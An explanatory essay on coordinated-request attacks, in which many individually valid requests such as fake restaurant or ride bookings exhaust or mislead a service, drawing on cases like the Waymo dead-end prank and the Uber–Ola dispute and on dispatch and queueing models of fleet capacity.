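# Coordinated valid requests as an attack on ride fleets and AI agents

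## What a coordinated-request attack is

In a coordinated-request attack, one person or group arranges a set of requests that are each acceptable on their own but together make a service unavailable, mislead it or exploit it. The attack involves no break-in or forged message. The idea is older than robotaxis and AI agents.

In early 2022, somebody used fake bookings to fill most of a Sunday at Rafters at Riverside House, a restaurant in Derbyshire. The Caterer's *Restaurant to contact police after fraudster makes fake bookings for more than 100 covers* reported 23 online bookings for 109 people, made from three internet addresses within two hours. The booking software accepted all of them. Staff discovered the bookings were fake only when they rang ahead to confirm and found a phone number with too few digits, then several wrong numbers and emails that bounced. The number of diners expected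 that Sunday fell from about 100 to 16. *'Malicious' prankster makes 23 fake bookings at Rafters at The Riverside Hotel restaurant* (Dawn-Hiscox, 2022) reported a possible loss of £4,000, at £40 a head.

Any one of these bookings would have been an ordinary no-show, which restaurants put up with every week. The damage came from the total.

A valid request is one that passes every check the service applies to that request alone, whether or not the sender is honest. Validity therefore depends on how good the checks are. The booking with the short phone number was valid at Rafters because the software let it through. Better checks would have stopped that booking, but not a false one with a working number. An honest family and a prankster can both ask for a table for four at one o'clock on Sunday, and a service that judges each request only by its contents has to give both the same answer. It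 either accepts the prankster's booking or turns the family away.

Let V(r) be the service's check on a single request r, and let H(S) be the harm done by a set of requests S. In a coordinated-request attack, every request in S passes V and H(S) is large, but any one request alone does almost no harm. No stricter version of V can compute H(S), because H depends on the whole set and V's only input is a single request.

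### Denial of service

The nearest established idea in computer security is denial of service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)*, defines it as preventing authorised access to a resource or delaying time-critical operations, where the relevant time may be milliseconds or hours. Most people now associate the term with outsiders who take down a website. An older definition fits the restaurant better. *A Formal Specification and Verification Method for the Prevention of Denial of Service* (Yu and Gligor, 1988) says that one group of authorised users denies service to another if it makes the service unavailable to them for longer than the intended and advertised waiting time.

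The definition includes a waiting time because a service can only deny people something it has promised them. If a service advertises a car in five minutes, a rider who waits longer has been denied what was promised, even if the car eventually comes.

Yu and Gligor also argued that preventing denial of service requires what they called user agreements, which are constraints on use of the service that all users must obey, and that the service cannot in general enforce these itself. Their users were programs sharing a computer, so applying this to human customers is an analogy, but a close one. For example, a restaurant relies on an unwritten agreement that people who book intend to come, which no booking form can verify.

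A distributed denial-of-service attack (DDoS) reaches the same end from many machines at once. *A Taxonomy of DDoS Attack and DDoS Defense Mechanisms* (Mirkovic and Reiher, 2004) describes two common ways to deny service. The attacker can send a few malformed packets (the small units in which data crosses a network) that make a program freeze or restart. Or the attacker can send a stream of traffic that uses up a key resource, leaving none for real clients. A repaired program can reject the malformed packets, but the stream may consist entirely of valid traffic.

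This is most evident with application requests, meaning requests for what the service exists to provide, such as a web page, a search or a booking. Root DNS servers, the machines at the top of the internet's address directory, exist to answer queries, and attackers send them queries just as legitimate users do. According to *Defending Root DNS Servers Against DDoS Using Layered Defenses* (2022), attack traffic "often appears identical in content to legitimate traffic". Defenders must then either add enough capacity to absorb the flood or judge the sender, for instance with a puzzle that only humans should be able to solve or a model of how normal clients behave.

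Mirkovic and Reiher also observed that the true victims are sometimes the people who rely on the target of the traffic, rather than the target itself. This happens outside networks too. When false bookings take up a fleet's or restaurant's capacity, part of the harm falls on the passenger who waits or the waiter who goes home without tips.

### Three aims

People arrange valid requests for different ends, and the ends matter because they determine where the harm appears and how long it lasts.

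One aim of a coordinated-request attack is to exhaust a resource. The standard name for the retail version is denial of inventory. *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory*, from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues threats to web applications, defines it as depleting stock without ever completing the purchase. Airlines suffer from it because many hold a chosen seat for between 30 minutes and several hours before asking for payment. *When Features Gets Exploited*, by Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues, reports a case from May 2022 in which attackers kept seats on one flight of an unnamed airline on unpaid hold until two days before departure. The airline runs hundreds of flights a week, but the attack on this one flight visibly changed the mix of party sizes across all its reservations, with a jump in bookings for six.

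The resource can also be money. The same researchers, most of whom work at the travel-technology company Amadeus, describe fraud in which attackers make an application send huge numbers of text messages, such as login codes, and take a share of the fees phone operators collect. In the attacks they studied, messages to Uzbekistan rose by more than 160,000%. The application's owner pays for the messages, and if they use up the contracted quota, customers may not get the login codes they need.

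A second aim is to send a false signal. Services treat requests as evidence of demand, and customers judge a service's quality by its results, so an attacker can mislead both by manufacturing requests. Over about three months in the winter of 2017–18, an employee of OpenTable, the largest American restaurant-booking service, made around 300 false reservations at 45 Chicago restaurants through a smaller rival called Reserve. BuzzFeed News' *An OpenTable Employee Was Fired After Making Hundreds Of Fake Restaurant Reservations* puts the no-shows at 1,200 to 1,300 diners. Complex's *OpenTable Employee Fired After Using Rival Service to Book Hundreds of Fake Reservations* (2018) describes restaurants turning other customers away at peak hours. Reserve's chief operating officer said the purpose was to make Reserve look bad. OpenTable fired the employee, who it said had acted alone. If Reserve is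 right about the motive, using up the tables was a way to convince restaurant owners that Reserve's customers do not turn up.

False signals can also change prices. Chiapponi and colleagues list forcing a fare down in order to buy at the lower price as one motive for unpaid holds, though they give no measured case of it.

The remaining aim is to accumulate something the service would not provide all at once. Web scraping is a familiar example. An airline has to show visitors the price of a seat to sell it, but somebody who collects every price on every route can resell the data or use it to work out how the pricing algorithm behaves. A distillation campaign, which queries one AI model in bulk to collect outputs for training another, has the same structure.

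These aims can overlap in one attack, as they did in Chicago, but their effects differ. Exhaustion shows up at once, and most of it stops when the requests stop. A false signal keeps doing damage for as long as anybody acts on it. With accumulation, the service may not turn anybody away, so it can seem to be running normally, and the loss appears later and elsewhere.

### Sybil accounts

The OpenTable employee used several email addresses from a few locations, so Reserve's system recorded one person as many customers. Accounts that one party controls and presents as different users are called Sybil accounts. The name comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers share work with no one in charge. The paper proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, it is practically never possible to be sure that two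 participants in such a network are distinct.

The proof assumes that the network makes every newcomer do some work to show that it is a separate machine, and that the weakest honest machine can manage the task. A party with ρ times the resources of that machine can then pass as ρ participants, so a hundred times the computing power gives it a hundred identities. This assumes the network tests everybody at the same time. If it tests newcomers one after another, a cheat can reuse the same resources for each test and create an unlimited number of false identities.

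A ride company or an AI provider is a central authority, so the theorem does not prove it vulnerable. It can ask for a payment card or a passport. Douceur's warning about implicit certification still applies, though. Implicit certification means treating a token, such as an email address, as proof of a separate person although its issuer never promised that. Customers also sign up one at a time over months, which is the unfavourable case in the proof.

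Coordinated-request attacks often use Sybil accounts but don't require them. In San Francisco, fifty real people with one honest account each carried out such an attack as a prank by each ordering a robotaxi to the same place. Participants in a virtual sit-in, a protest in which many people load a website together, can also do this with honest accounts. Perfect identity checks would have caught the Chicago scheme but would not have stopped the San Francisco prank.

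### Flash crowds

A flash crowd is a burst of real demand that nobody coordinated, such as the one after a concert ends or a government announces a new benefit. The term comes from a science-fiction story of the early 1970s in which cheap teleportation lets thousands of people converge on any interesting event.

Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002), in *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, studied server logs from two flash crowds (surges of legitimate visitors), one at a website where viewers played along with a television programme and one at a site carrying Chilean election results. The television site received 9.2 million requests in 100 minutes, 71% of its traffic for the day. The surge came from an increase in the number of visitors. Each visitor's request rate fell, presumably because the server had slowed down. Most usefully for a defender, many of the network neighbourhoods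 active during the crowd had sent requests before it, 43% at the television site and 83% at the election site. In traces of Code Red, a worm that spread through web servers in 2001, the share ranged from zero to 14%.

That difference is less useful here for telling a crowd from an attack, because the attacks in the comparison did not consist of valid requests. Code Red exploited a software flaw, and the study's other attackers were guessing passwords and being refused. Fifty local customers who agree on a prank resemble a site's usual users far more than hijacked machines scattered at random over the internet do. Jung and colleagues also noted that a flash crowd is legitimate access and an attack is not, but that this basic difference does not help separate the two automatically.

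Governments have publicly mistaken heavy legitimate demand for an attack. In March 2020, as Australia closed its pubs and cinemas because of Covid-19, the welfare portal myGov failed, and the minister responsible, Stuart Robert, blamed a "significant" DDoS attack. He withdrew the claim less than two hours later, according to iTnews' *Minister backflips on myGov DDoS attack claim*. About 95,000 people had tried to use a system built for 55,000. The mistake was not only his, since the surge had set off the system's own DDoS alarms, by his account in The Canberra Times' *Queues form outside Centrelink as myGov hit by cyber attack*.

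The American case took longer to clear up. In May 2017 the comedian John Oliver asked viewers to send comments on net neutrality to the Federal Communications Commission, whose comment system then failed. The agency blamed "deliberate attempts by external actors", but its inspector general concluded in August 2018 that there had been no such attack, as Cavanagh (2018) reported in Education Week. The likely causes were a flash crowd and faults in the site's design. PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* quotes the inspector general's report, which named some signs of coordination that investigators had looked for and not found, including identical requests and large waves of simultaneous activity. These signs are reasonable to look for, but a television audience following the same link at the same moment could produce very similar ones.

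The opposite error, mistaking an attack for normal demand, is harder to notice. In Chicago the false bookings peaked on Valentine's Day, when every restaurant expects a full reservation list. The employee even confirmed them, one owner told ABC7 Chicago, so the restaurants blocked off the tables. To each restaurant, the no-shows looked like bad luck. Reserve, which could see the bookings at all 45 restaurants, found the pattern only after it noticed anomalies in its data and heard complaints from several of them.

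The same pattern of requests can therefore come from an attack or from ordinary demand on a busy evening. The difference is collective intent, the shared purpose behind the requests, which may not be visible in any single one. Chiapponi and colleagues call it an inherent challenge to prove even that requests from different addresses are connected, let alone what they are for.

### Neighbouring attacks that fall outside

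Several other attacks on fleets and agents do not depend on coordinated requests. A thief who uses a stolen account harms its owner with the first request. Someone who hacks a vehicle bypasses the request system. Prompt injection, in which malicious text is hidden in a web page or email that an agent reads, works through the content of one input. These attacks are serious, but defending against them requires securing accounts, vehicles and inputs, not understanding the combined effect of many requests.

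A more similar kind of attack uses single requests designed to require heavy computation. *A Survey of Distributed Denial of Service Attacks and Defenses* (2020) distinguishes these from floods of legitimate-looking requests. The sender chooses database queries that take unusually long to process, and some related attacks need only one computer. A service can detect such a request by examining it alone, and can cap the work that any one request may trigger. The distinction is less clear in practice. *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025) notes that many application-level attacks do harm through the computing burden rather than the number of packets, and ordinary requests to an AI model also vary widely in how much computation they need. A workable test is whether a normal customer might send the same request for their own reasons. If so, it belongs in the coordinated-request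 category, however much computation it needs.

Driverless fleets and AI agents are exposed to coordinated requests because they accept work automatically, whereas at Rafters somebody picked up a telephone. A driverless car has no driver to point out the twenty others waiting at the same kerb. An agent that handles one message at a time also works without a clerk who has seen the previous thousand.

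## Fake and no-show bookings against ride fleets

A false ride booking ties up a vehicle just as a false restaurant booking ties up a table, but it also sends the vehicle across town. The vehicle earns nothing while it drives to the pickup, waits at the kerb, and drives back to where the customers are.

### The life of a booking

When a ride service accepts a request, its dispatch software assigns a vehicle and removes it from the pool available to other riders. ABC13's *Uber vs Lyft* (2014), a report on fake orders against Lyft, explained that a driver who answers one disappears from the app's map. The vehicle drives to the pick-up point and waits. If the customer cancels or does not appear within a time limit, the vehicle returns to the pool, but it may now be far from the next customer.

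How much service a false booking uses up therefore depends on when it ends. In January 2014, Uber and a rival app, Gett, disagreed about how quickly Uber employees in New York had cancelled cars they ordered from Gett. Gett counted more than a hundred cars in three days, according to CNNMoney (2014). Mobile Marketing Magazine's *GetTaxi Blames Rival Uber for Denial-of-service Attack* (2014) gives nearly 200 bookings by about a dozen people, who cancelled once the driver was on the way or had arrived. Uber admitted the requests and apologised in its *Statement on NYC Driver Outreach* (2014), but said its staff had cancelled within seconds, so that drivers lost no time, and that it had paid the cancellation fees. Each booking would have used several minutes of a driver's time by Gett's account, but almost none by Uber's.

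Each order gave Uber's staff the driver's mobile number, so they did not need the car to arrive. Uber later texted the drivers offers of work. The aim was to collect a list of a competitor's drivers, although Gett called the orders a denial-of-service attack.

If false bookings arrive at a rate λ over a long period and each holds a vehicle for an average time T, they keep an average of N = λT vehicles out of service. Sixty false bookings an hour that each hold a car for ten minutes keep ten cars idle on average. Losing ten cars might have little effect across a large city, but if all ten came from one neighbourhood, people there could wait a long time for a ride.

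### San Francisco, July 2025

The best-known case of no-show bookings against a driverless fleet was a prank. Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer who had pulled similar stunts before, described it on X in October 2025, about three months after it happened. By his account, quoted in *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025), 50 people went to "San Francisco's longest dead-end street" at dusk and all ordered a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at the same time. Nobody got in, and the cars left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee for each car, so the group paid at most $250. Waymo eventually disabled all rides within two blocks until the morning.

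Walz is the only source for nearly all of this, including the month, the number of people and the length of the shutdown. SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Pranksters DDOS Attack* (2025) could not establish which street it was. In Waymo's one comment, reported by Carscoops (2025), a spokesperson told the magazine Road & Track that the service automatically detects and limits the number of rides to a specific area, that it had kept further cars from reaching the street, and that simultaneous requests from busy places are not unusual. The comment confirms that something happened and that Waymo intervened, but not the figure of 50 or the closure until morning. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered*, notes that neither Waymo nor California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded when Fortune asked again for an article in August 2026.

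Waymo's comment also casts doubt on the headlines. Walz wrote that 50 people ordered cars, which several outlets reported as 50 cars on the street. If Waymo stopped some of the cars on the way, fewer than 50 arrived. Neither Walz nor Waymo has published a count.

The harm is similarly uncertain. Carscoops wrote that the cars clogged traffic and that nobody nearby could have found a free Waymo. But Walz recalled three or four human drivers who laughed and drove around the robotaxis, which suggests the road was not blocked. If Walz is right about the shutdown, the clearest loss came from Waymo's own response. The shutdown ended the attack, but people who lived within those two blocks could not order a car there for the rest of the night, long after the pranksters' cars had gone.

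Walz compared the episode to the end of a big concert. The two may well look alike to a dispatch system in the first few minutes, but after a concert demand shrinks as each car takes passengers away. On the dead-end street, the cars left empty and the customers stayed.

Hong cited the prank as an example of the cybersecurity risks of robotaxis. Hong noted that it happened despite California rules requiring manufacturers to monitor and maintain their fleets safely and to follow federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity. But the pranksters did not tamper with any vehicle or its software, and even a perfectly secure car would have driven to the dead end because a paying customer had requested the ride.

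### Moscow, September 2022

Three years earlier, a similar incident had involved a fleet with human drivers. On the morning of 1 September 2022, Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, sent drivers to the Fili district of western Moscow to collect passengers who did not exist. The taxis jammed Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road into the centre. Yandex said in a statement quoted in Vice's *Hackers Create Traffic Jam in Moscow by Ordering Dozens of Taxis* that "several dozen drivers received bulk orders" and that it had resolved the problem in less than an hour. The company declined to give further details.

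Other accounts describe a larger and longer incident. Holroyd, in *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow*, reports that hundreds of drivers were involved and that the company said drivers lost 40 minutes, but also cites Forbes for a jam of more than two hours. Holderith (2022), in *Hacked Russian Taxi App Orders Dozens of Cabs to the Same Address*, gives a range of 40 minutes to two hours, and the hacker collective Anonymous claimed about three hours, according to Carscoops (2022). Some of these figures may measure different things, since Yandex could have stopped the false orders within the hour while the resulting jam took much longer to clear.

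The orders were valid requests only if the attackers placed them through ordinary accounts, so that each one passed Yandex's checks. If the attackers broke in and planted the orders behind those checks, the incident was a hack rather than a coordinated-request attack. Several outlets reported a break-in. Newsweek wrote that Yandex had told Forbes's Russian site it was hacked, and that the company had fixed the technical vulnerability involved. Holderith wrote that Yandex had confirmed a breach, and Carscoops repeated a report from Hackread that the attackers had bypassed security mechanisms.

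The company's quoted statement is more limited. It refers to bulk orders and to a better algorithm "for detecting and preventing such attacks". Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022), citing a statement to the state news agency TASS, describes the remedy as a reworked routing algorithm. BornCity's *Yandex Go hacked, someone orders all cabs in Moscow to the square* (2022), which summarises the Forbes report, says the press service called the event a malfunction. Better detection is a natural remedy if each order had looked acceptable on its own, whereas a hole in the access controls would need to be closed. The wording therefore suggests valid requests, but only weakly, because a company also has reasons not to disclose a vulnerability.

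The motive is just as unclear. Accounts using the name Anonymous said the group had worked with the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer organisation formed after Russia's invasion, which would make the jam political sabotage. Yandex did not name a culprit. BornCity also relays a claim, passed on through several sources, that drivers' screens showed a message urging them to switch to a competitor, Wheely, and that this was a diversion.

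### Rival companies

The largest alleged campaigns came from competitors, in markets where companies competed for drivers as much as for passengers. In January 2014, after the Gett affair, Uber told CNNMoney that its New York team would "tone down their sales tactics". In August Lyft gave CNNMoney data that suggested it had not. According to CNNMoney, Lyft counted 5,560 rides that 177 Uber employees had requested and cancelled since 3 October 2013, all but 68 of them after Uber's statement. Lyft had compared the phone numbers of known Uber recruiters with those on accounts that cancelled rides. It found no sign that Uber's head office had ordered the cancellations or knew of them.

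The evidence is stronger against a few people than against the whole group. Seven Lyft drivers identified one passenger, who had cancelled 300 rides in about two weeks, as an Uber recruiter. The same phone number led to 21 other accounts, bringing the passenger's cancellations to 1,524. Another recruiter created 14 accounts and cancelled 680 rides. These two people account for 40% of all the cancellations, and ordinary changes of plan cannot explain their numbers. The other 175 people averaged about 19 cancellations each over ten months, or about two a month, which a frequent customer might reach innocently. Lyft's method could not distinguish a recruiter who cancelled on purpose from one who used Lyft to get around.

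Uber first suggested that some of the people might be ordinary riders, since it had offered credits to anyone who recruited a driver. CNNMoney pointed out that cancelling the ride would defeat the purpose of recruiting. The next day Uber called the claims "baseless and simply untrue" and said that Lyft's drivers and employees, including a founder, had cancelled 12,900 trips on Uber. Lyft called that false, according to The Next Web's *Uber strikes back, claims Lyft employees have canceled 12,900 trips* (2014). The two totals are not comparable because Uber gave no period or breakdown for its figure and included drivers, a far larger group than recruiters.

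Later that month The Verge published an investigation of Uber's recruiting programme. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Investigation details Uber's coordinated plan for undermining the competition*, Uber replied that it never used tactics that stop drivers earning a living, and that this included "never intentionally canceling rides". This is hard to reconcile with Uber's admission in January that its staff had requested Gett cars and cancelled them seconds later.

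Two years later, in March 2016, Uber sued its Indian rival Ola in the Delhi High Court. In its petition, which Bar & Bench obtained, Uber alleged that Ola had created 93,859 false rider accounts and used them to make 405,649 false bookings. Uber asked for an injunction and about 496 million rupees in damages (roughly $7.5 million at the time). Ola denied the allegations. Its lawyer called them a "media gimmick", and its spokesman said the company had told the court that they were "frivolous and false", according to Reuters' *Uber Sues Indian Rival For Fake Accounts, Bookings* (2016).

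If the petition is accurate, Ola used Sybil accounts on a large scale and spread the bookings thinly enough that a typical account's cancellations would not stand out. The average was just over four bookings per account, compared with almost 70 for the busiest recruiter in Lyft's data.

Uber's figures are not all consistent, however. Its counsel told the court that there were more than 50,000 fake cancellations between August and March, or 8–10% of its bookings. That implies about 500,000 to 625,000 bookings in total, and 405,649 would be well over half of them. The two sets of numbers must cover different cities or periods, or one of them is wrong.

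Reuters' *Uber v Ola* (2016), based on court filings and interviews, describes how Uber built its case. In November 2015, after drivers complained of unusually many cancellations, Uber set up a team of seven to investigate. Using the locations and internet addresses logged when customers opened their accounts, the team traced 660 accounts (0.7% of the total) to a building in Pune that housed an Ola office. It said most of the others came from near Ola's office in Bengaluru. The strength of that evidence depends on how near they were, because millions of people live in the city.

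A source close to Ola told Reuters that the company's checks had found no correlations, and that anybody could have compiled Uber's list of names and phone numbers from public sources in a few hours. Reuters called dozens of the numbers and found most out of service, which is consistent with false accounts but does not show who opened them. One number, which Uber linked to 74 cancellations, reached a student in Pune who said he had made no repeated cancellations. Another belonged to a man whom Uber accused of creating 30 false accounts. He said he had worked for Ola but denied creating the accounts.

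The harm done by the false bookings is also hard to isolate, and nobody has done so. Uber said that more than 23,000 drivers left between September 2015 and February 2016 because of Ola's interference. But it also accused Ola of impersonating Uber staff in text messages and phone calls, including calls on New Year's Eve that told drivers in Delhi to switch off the app. The two companies were also competing for drivers with incentives throughout this period. The direct expense was small. Rediff's *Taxi warfare* (2016) reports that Uber paid about 500,000 rupees in cancellation charges, a tenth of one per cent of the damages it sought.

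The judge, Vipin Sanghi, recorded a statement by Ola's counsel that the company had made no false accounts, bookings or cancellations and did not intend to, and ordered Ola to abide by it. He made no finding on whether Ola had done so in the past. A suit that appears to be the same one was still before the court almost four years later, when Justice Endlaw issued a 2020 order in *Uber India Systems Private Limited & Anr vs Ani Technologies Private Limited*. The defendant named in that order is Ola's parent company. No final ruling appears to be public.

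### Motive, cost and discovery

| Case | Motive | Scale | Duration | Who bore the cost | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | Prank | 50 people; number of cars unknown | About ten minutes' wait; rides off nearby until morning | Waymo and people in the closed area | Waymo's automatic limits; later the organiser's posts |
| Yandex Taxi, Moscow, 2022 | Unproven; Anonymous claimed a political one | Several dozen drivers, or hundreds | 40 minutes to three hours | Drivers and other motorists | A visible traffic jam |
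| Gett, New York, 2014 | Recruiting drivers | 100 to 200 bookings | Three days | Drivers, by Gett's account | Cancellations, then texts from Uber |
| Lyft, United States, 2013–14 (alleged) | Recruiting drivers | 5,560 bookings | Ten months | Drivers and waiting passengers | Drivers' reports and matching phone numbers |
| Uber, India, 2015–16 (alleged) | Disrupting a rival | 405,649 bookings | About seven months | Uber and its drivers | Drivers' complaints |

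The number of bookings is a poor guide to how many cars an attack removes at once. Lyft's 5,560 cancellations came to about 18 a day across the United States. If each false booking held a car for 15 minutes, which is a guess, N = λT gives an average of a fifth of one car out of service. On the same assumption, the bookings alleged in India, spread over the months Uber's counsel named, would have idled around 20 cars at a time across the country. Fifty people on one street may briefly have tied up more cars than either campaign did on average.

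The commercial campaigns could still do harm by wearing drivers down, even if passengers barely noticed a shortage. A driver who arrives at several empty kerbs in one evening has lost fuel and income, and is more likely to consider a rival's offer of work. Human drivers bear much of the cost of a false booking unless the company compensates them, as Yandex said it would arrange to do. A robotaxi company bears the cost of idle time itself and has no drivers for a competitor to recruit, so the competitor would gain less from this kind of harassment. It would gain only the waiting customers who switched to its app.

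Companies also noticed the attacks much sooner when the vehicles converged on one place. In Moscow and San Francisco they reacted the same day, while scattered bookings went on for months. Uber's counsel said the cancellations in India began in August, but the company formed a team to investigate them only in November, in response to complaints from drivers. At Lyft, too, drivers identified the recruiters. A robotaxi company would have no drivers to complain, so it would have to find the same scattered pattern in its own booking records.

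## How a burst of requests spreads through dispatch and remote assistance

A fleet loses more rides to false bookings than the occupied cars would have provided. With fewer free cars, the nearest one is usually further from the next customer, so each job takes longer. A robotaxi fleet also relies on remote assistance staff, who respond when a car requests guidance. If many cars need help at once, they wait for the same few people.

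### Fewer cars and longer pick-ups

A car working for a customer drives empty to the pick-up and then carries the passenger. If V cars are busy with such jobs, pick-ups take P hours on average and rides take R hours, then

rides per hour = V / (P + R)

Suppose a fleet has 100 busy cars, with five-minute pick-ups and 15-minute rides. Each job lasts 20 minutes, so the fleet completes 300 rides an hour. If false bookings occupy 20 of the cars and pick-ups stretch to nine minutes for the other 80, each remaining job lasts 24 minutes and the fleet completes 200 rides an hour. The fleet loses a third of its rides even though false bookings occupy only a fifth of its cars. With five-minute pick-ups, the 80 cars would have completed 240 rides, so 60 of the lost rides come from the missing cars and 40 from the longer pick-ups.

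At any moment before the attack, 25 cars were driving empty to pick up a customer and 75 were carrying one. Afterwards, the fleet had fewer cars available for real customers, yet more of them (30) were driving empty to pickups and only 50 were carrying passengers.

The nine-minute pick-up time is an assumption, and the true figure depends on how many idle cars remain. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017) note in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* that if cars drove in straight lines at a constant speed, the average pick-up time would be inversely proportional to the square root of the density of idle cars. By that rule, the average pick-up time rises from five minutes to nine when the number of idle cars falls to about 31% of normal, for example from 40 to 12.

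### The wild goose chase

Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, economists of whom one worked at Uber, wanted to know what happens when a ride-hailing platform accepts more requests than it can comfortably serve. Their version of the capacity relation starts from the whole fleet and subtracts the idle cars. Adding a term for the N cars that false bookings hold gives

rides per hour = (fleet − idle − N) / (P + R)

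An idle car is useful because it is close to somebody who may soon want a ride. When the platform sends one of its last idle cars to a distant customer, it gains a busy car, which raises the top of the fraction, but it also lengthens later pick-ups, which raises the bottom. Past a certain point the second effect is larger, and the harder the platform tries to serve everybody, the fewer rides it completes. Castillo and colleagues call this a wild goose chase.

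Slack is the number of idle cars divided by the number on their way to a pick-up. The chase begins when slack falls below the elasticity of pick-up time. This elasticity is the percentage by which pick-up time rises when idle cars become 1% scarcer. Under the square-root rule it is one half, so the chase begins once a fleet has fewer than one idle car for every two on their way to a customer. For Manhattan, Castillo and colleagues estimate the threshold at between a quarter and a half.

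This makes a fleet's reserve smaller than its number of idle cars. Suppose the fleet in the earlier example has 40 idle cars besides its 100 busy ones, and customers keep asking for 300 rides an hour. Under the square-root rule, the smallest fleet that can complete 300 rides an hour has about 130 cars, with 75 carrying passengers, 37 driving to pick-ups that now take more than seven minutes, and 18 idle. If false bookings hold fewer than ten of the fleet's 140 cars, passengers wait a little longer but all of them still travel. If they hold 20, the fleet cannot complete 300 rides an hour however long pick-ups take, and waits grow until enough customers give up.

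Castillo and colleagues looked for the effect in Uber's Manhattan records from December 2016 to February 2017, divided into half-hour periods. Among periods with a similar number of drivers, completed trips first rose with pick-up times and then fell, as the theory predicts. Slack was below one half in 11.4% of the periods and below one quarter in 1.36%. When slack was high, 10% to 15% of requested trips were not completed. As slack fell toward one half, that share rose sharply, mostly because riders cancelled. These were ordinary busy periods with no known attack, so a fleet can already be close to the threshold when false bookings arrive.

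The evidence fits a long, city-wide attack better than a short, local one. The model describes a steady state in a uniform area, and the data are averages over half an hour and all of Manhattan. Castillo and colleagues mention that idle drivers from nearby had served sudden local demand, such as after a concert, even when the area itself had almost no idle cars. Nearby drivers may also be able to serve a prank that fills one street for ten minutes, without the city falling into a wild goose chase.

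Robotaxis also lack one feedback loop found in the Uber model, in which longer pick-ups reduce drivers' earnings, some drivers go home, and pick-ups lengthen again. Robotaxis can stay in service when business is bad. However, a company that owns a fixed fleet cannot attract extra drivers by raising fares. It can only reduce demand, ration rides or limit how far it sends a car. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025), the published version of the study, concludes that some changes to the matching algorithm can prevent chases, though variable prices work better.

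It is less clear whether the damage outlasts the attack. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025) presents a model in which a city can settle into either a normal state or a wild goose chase with the same demand and number of drivers. If real cities behave this way, a short burst of false bookings could push a fleet into the bad state and leave it there after the bookings stop. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues analyse the two states but not how a city moves from one to the other. Castillo and colleagues, however, found only one equilibrium whenever they fitted their 2017 model to Manhattan. In Li and colleagues' model, the right limits on matching distance remove the bad state.

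### Areas as queues

A fleet with plenty of cars downtown can have none in the suburbs. Three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied attacks on a fleet's distribution by dividing the city into areas and treating each one as a queue. Cars, rather than passengers, wait in line, and each arriving passenger takes the car at the front.

*Price of Anarchy of Mobility-as-a-Service Rivalry* (Thai, Yuan and Bayen, 2015), a set of slides about competition between ride companies, models how cars move between areas. Passengers appear in area i at an average rate φᵢ. If a car is waiting, the passenger takes it to area j with some fixed probability, and after the average travel time for that route the car joins the line at j. If no car is waiting, the passenger leaves and the company loses the ride. In this model, called a Jackson network, the long-run probability that area i has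 a car available is proportional to πᵢ / φᵢ, where πᵢ is the rate at which cars arrive there.

Passenger trips alone will not keep cars balanced between areas. Suppose that 60 people an hour travel from the suburbs to downtown and 40 travel the other way. Cars pile up downtown unless the company sends 20 empty ones back every hour, which is called rebalancing. If false reservations also draw ten empty cars an hour from the suburbs to downtown, the company has to send back 30. Each false reservation moves an empty car away from passengers, and the company needs a second empty trip to undo it.

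Yuan, Thai and Bayen (2016), in *ZUbers against ZLyfts Apocalypse*, added such reservations to the network and used data from 75 million New York taxi trips. In simulation, an attacker who controlled a fraction of the cars through false reservations could empty almost any chosen part of the city. They demonstrated this by making the pattern of missing taxis in Manhattan spell "Cal", their university's nickname. But they also found that the attacker's returns diminished, and estimated that countermeasures raising the cost of an attack above $15 could protect the city's services. That figure presumably applies to each false reservation, since cancellation fees are one way to reach it. Thai, Bayen and Yuan (2018), in *Resiliency of Mobility-as-a-Service Systems to Denial-of-Service Attacks*, extended the analysis to a billion taxi rides and again arrived at $15.

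They therefore conclude that a fleet can be resilient without being able to absorb every false booking, if it can make false bookings unprofitable. This works against a rival company that hopes to pick up the stranded passengers, and the model compares the rival's gain with the cost of the bookings. The model is of little use for predicting the behavior of people with no commercial motive, such as the San Francisco pranksters, who paid $5 each. The amount also depends on New York taxi data and on what the model assumes a rival would earn.

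False bookings have diminishing returns in the Berkeley network that the slides describe, but in a wild goose chase the damage accelerates once spare cars run out. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about a passenger with no car nearby. In the Berkeley network, the passenger gives up at once, so the company never sends a car from far away and pick-ups never get longer. An attacker who has already emptied an area gains nothing from more false bookings there. In the model of Castillo and colleagues, the platform does send a distant car, and the long drive takes that car away from other customers. A fleet that matches only over short distances should resemble the Berkeley network, while one that accepts any request it can eventually reach is more exposed to a wild goose chase.

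The queueing approach also leaves out traffic jams. The earlier model in *A Queueing Network Approach to the Analysis and Control of Mobility-On-Demand Systems* (2014) treats each road as a queue with unlimited servers, so any number of cars can use it without slowing each other down. The 2015 slides likewise give each route a fixed average travel time. These models can show where cars are missing, but not what happens when dozens of them meet on one street.

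### Later simulations

Lei and Ukkusuri (2024), in *Adversarial Booking Attack for Autonomous On-demand Mobility Services*, included traffic in their simulation of New York. They modeled morning, evening and night-time hours on three workdays in April 2023, in 90-minute runs with false bookings during the middle 30 minutes. As protection, the simulated platform allowed each account only one request at a time and required a five-minute wait after a cancellation. Even so, a limited number of accounts caused what Lei and Ukkusuri describe as a significant reduction in service.

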